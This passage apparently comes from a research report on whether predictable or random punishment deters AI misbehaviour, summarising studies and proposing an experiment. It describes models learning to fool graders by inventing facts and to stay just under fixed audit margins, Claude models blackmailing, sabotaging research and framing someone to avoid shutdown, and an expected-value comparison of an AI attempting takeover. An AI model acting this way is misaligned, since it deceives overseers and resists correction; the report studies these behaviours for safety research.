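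Some of this training may also teach a model to answer the test questions without making it much more cautious. Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options, which a real opportunity to take over would also lack, and let models divide a budget as they liked. Models trained on the original test often answered in the style of their training examples and put the whole budget on the gamble.

### Does the predictability of punishment matter?

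No published experiment appears to have directly tested this report's central question by telling a model about a possible human response and varying only how predictable that response is. The closest is *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of training.

The researchers trained small models, with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, to earn high scores from an automated grader that was easy to fool. One version of the grader, for instance, rewarded confident details, and models trained on it learned to invent facts about nonexistent books and places. The researchers then audited some answers at random. An audited answer received a score from a more reliable grader, minus a penalty if the original score had been much too high. The penalty was conditional, since a model could avoid it by giving answers that deserved their scores.

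Wang and colleagues changed the audit rate and the size of the fine together, keeping the average fine for a given offence the same. Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones, which were barely better than no audits. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% made independent judges prefer the model's answers about 4 percentage points more often.

This matches the evidence that certainty deters people better than severity, but there are two simpler explanations. One is that frequent audits reduced the average gain from cheating, even though the average fine was the same. An audit removes the undeserved part of the score as well as imposing a fine. For each undeserved point, a 2% audit rate removes an average of 0.02 points, and a 20% rate removes 0.2.

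Rare audits also give a model fewer examples to learn from. The main training runs used 512 answers per step, so a 2% audit rate would cover about ten. The models were adjusting to fines they had already received, whereas deterrence requires an AI to anticipate a punishment and decide against the act.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, some audits followed a fixed rule and checked every answer whose score was suspiciously high by a set margin. Slightly more training answers than expected then fell just below that margin, which the researchers call a first sign that the models were learning to avoid the rule. Random audits worked equally well per audit and had no margin to stay below. The result supports random inspection, but it doesn't show whether an unpredictable punisher would deter a model.

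An experiment to fill the gap could give an agent a long, realistic task in which obeying a rule earns, say, 60 points and breaking it earns 100. Researchers would tell the agent about a different penalty in each group of runs, keeping the average loss for breaking the rule roughly the same.

| What the prompt says about penalties | Average for breaking the rule | Average for obeying | What would make a model obey |
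|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | Caring about the rule itself |
| Rule-breakers certainly lose 30% of their points | 70 | 60 | Caring about the rule itself |
| Rule-breakers have a 30% chance of losing everything | 70 | 60 | That, or risk aversion |
| Rule-breakers have a 10% to 50% chance of losing everything, with the exact odds undisclosed | About 70 | 60 | That, risk aversion or ambiguity aversion |
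| Everyone has a 30% chance of losing everything | 70 | 42 | Caring about the rule itself |

If more models obeyed in the third row than in the second, randomness itself would be deterring them. A further increase in the fourth row would suggest that hiding the odds also helps. If fewer obeyed in the last row than in the first, unavoidable danger would be making them behave worse, as the model of unconditional risk predicts.

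The researchers would first have to check that points affect the models' choices, by seeing whether the models choose more points over fewer when no rule is involved. They could then compare a penalty imposed by a random device with one imposed, at the same stated odds, by an official whom the prompt describes as hot-tempered. Some runs should also include a less detectable way to break the rule, because a threat that seems to prevent violations might only lead the model to hide them when it can. The test should look as much like ordinary work as possible, and the researchers should actually carry out the penalties.

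### Changing what the model wants

Anthropic responded to the blackmail results by changing how it trained its models. Kutasov and colleagues compared several methods on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the figure fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well, although the AI in these conversations was never under threat. In a separate experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

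According to Anthropic's announcement, *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

The models still faced shutdown however well they behaved, so a threat to punish blackmail would have added little deterrence. Training worked by changing how the models judged their options. In one response after the training on ethical advice, the model considered blackmail, rejected it as a betrayal of basic principles, and concluded that the company had the right to shut the model down.

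In the first worked example, an AI with a 70% chance of success compared an attempt worth 70 with compliance worth 60. If the AI's dislike of what the attempt involved lowered the attempt's value by 15, it would comply without any threat of retaliation. This dislike would not shrink as the AI became better at predicting or surviving human revenge. But if the AI had a 99% chance of success, the dislike would have to lower the attempt's value by more than 39 for the AI to comply.

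Success on one test may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests its good behaviour was partly tied to a character it had learned to play. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which even their best models would take harmful action on their own.

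One advantage of threats is that they might restrain an AI whose training had failed, but only if it could still be punished and still had something to lose. Human unpredictability could undermine the second condition. Developers can use both threats and training, but nobody seems to have compared them on the same model. Running the experiment in the table before and after this kind of training would show how much a threat adds once a model has better values, and whether a model that obeys out of principle still does so when humans punish it at random.
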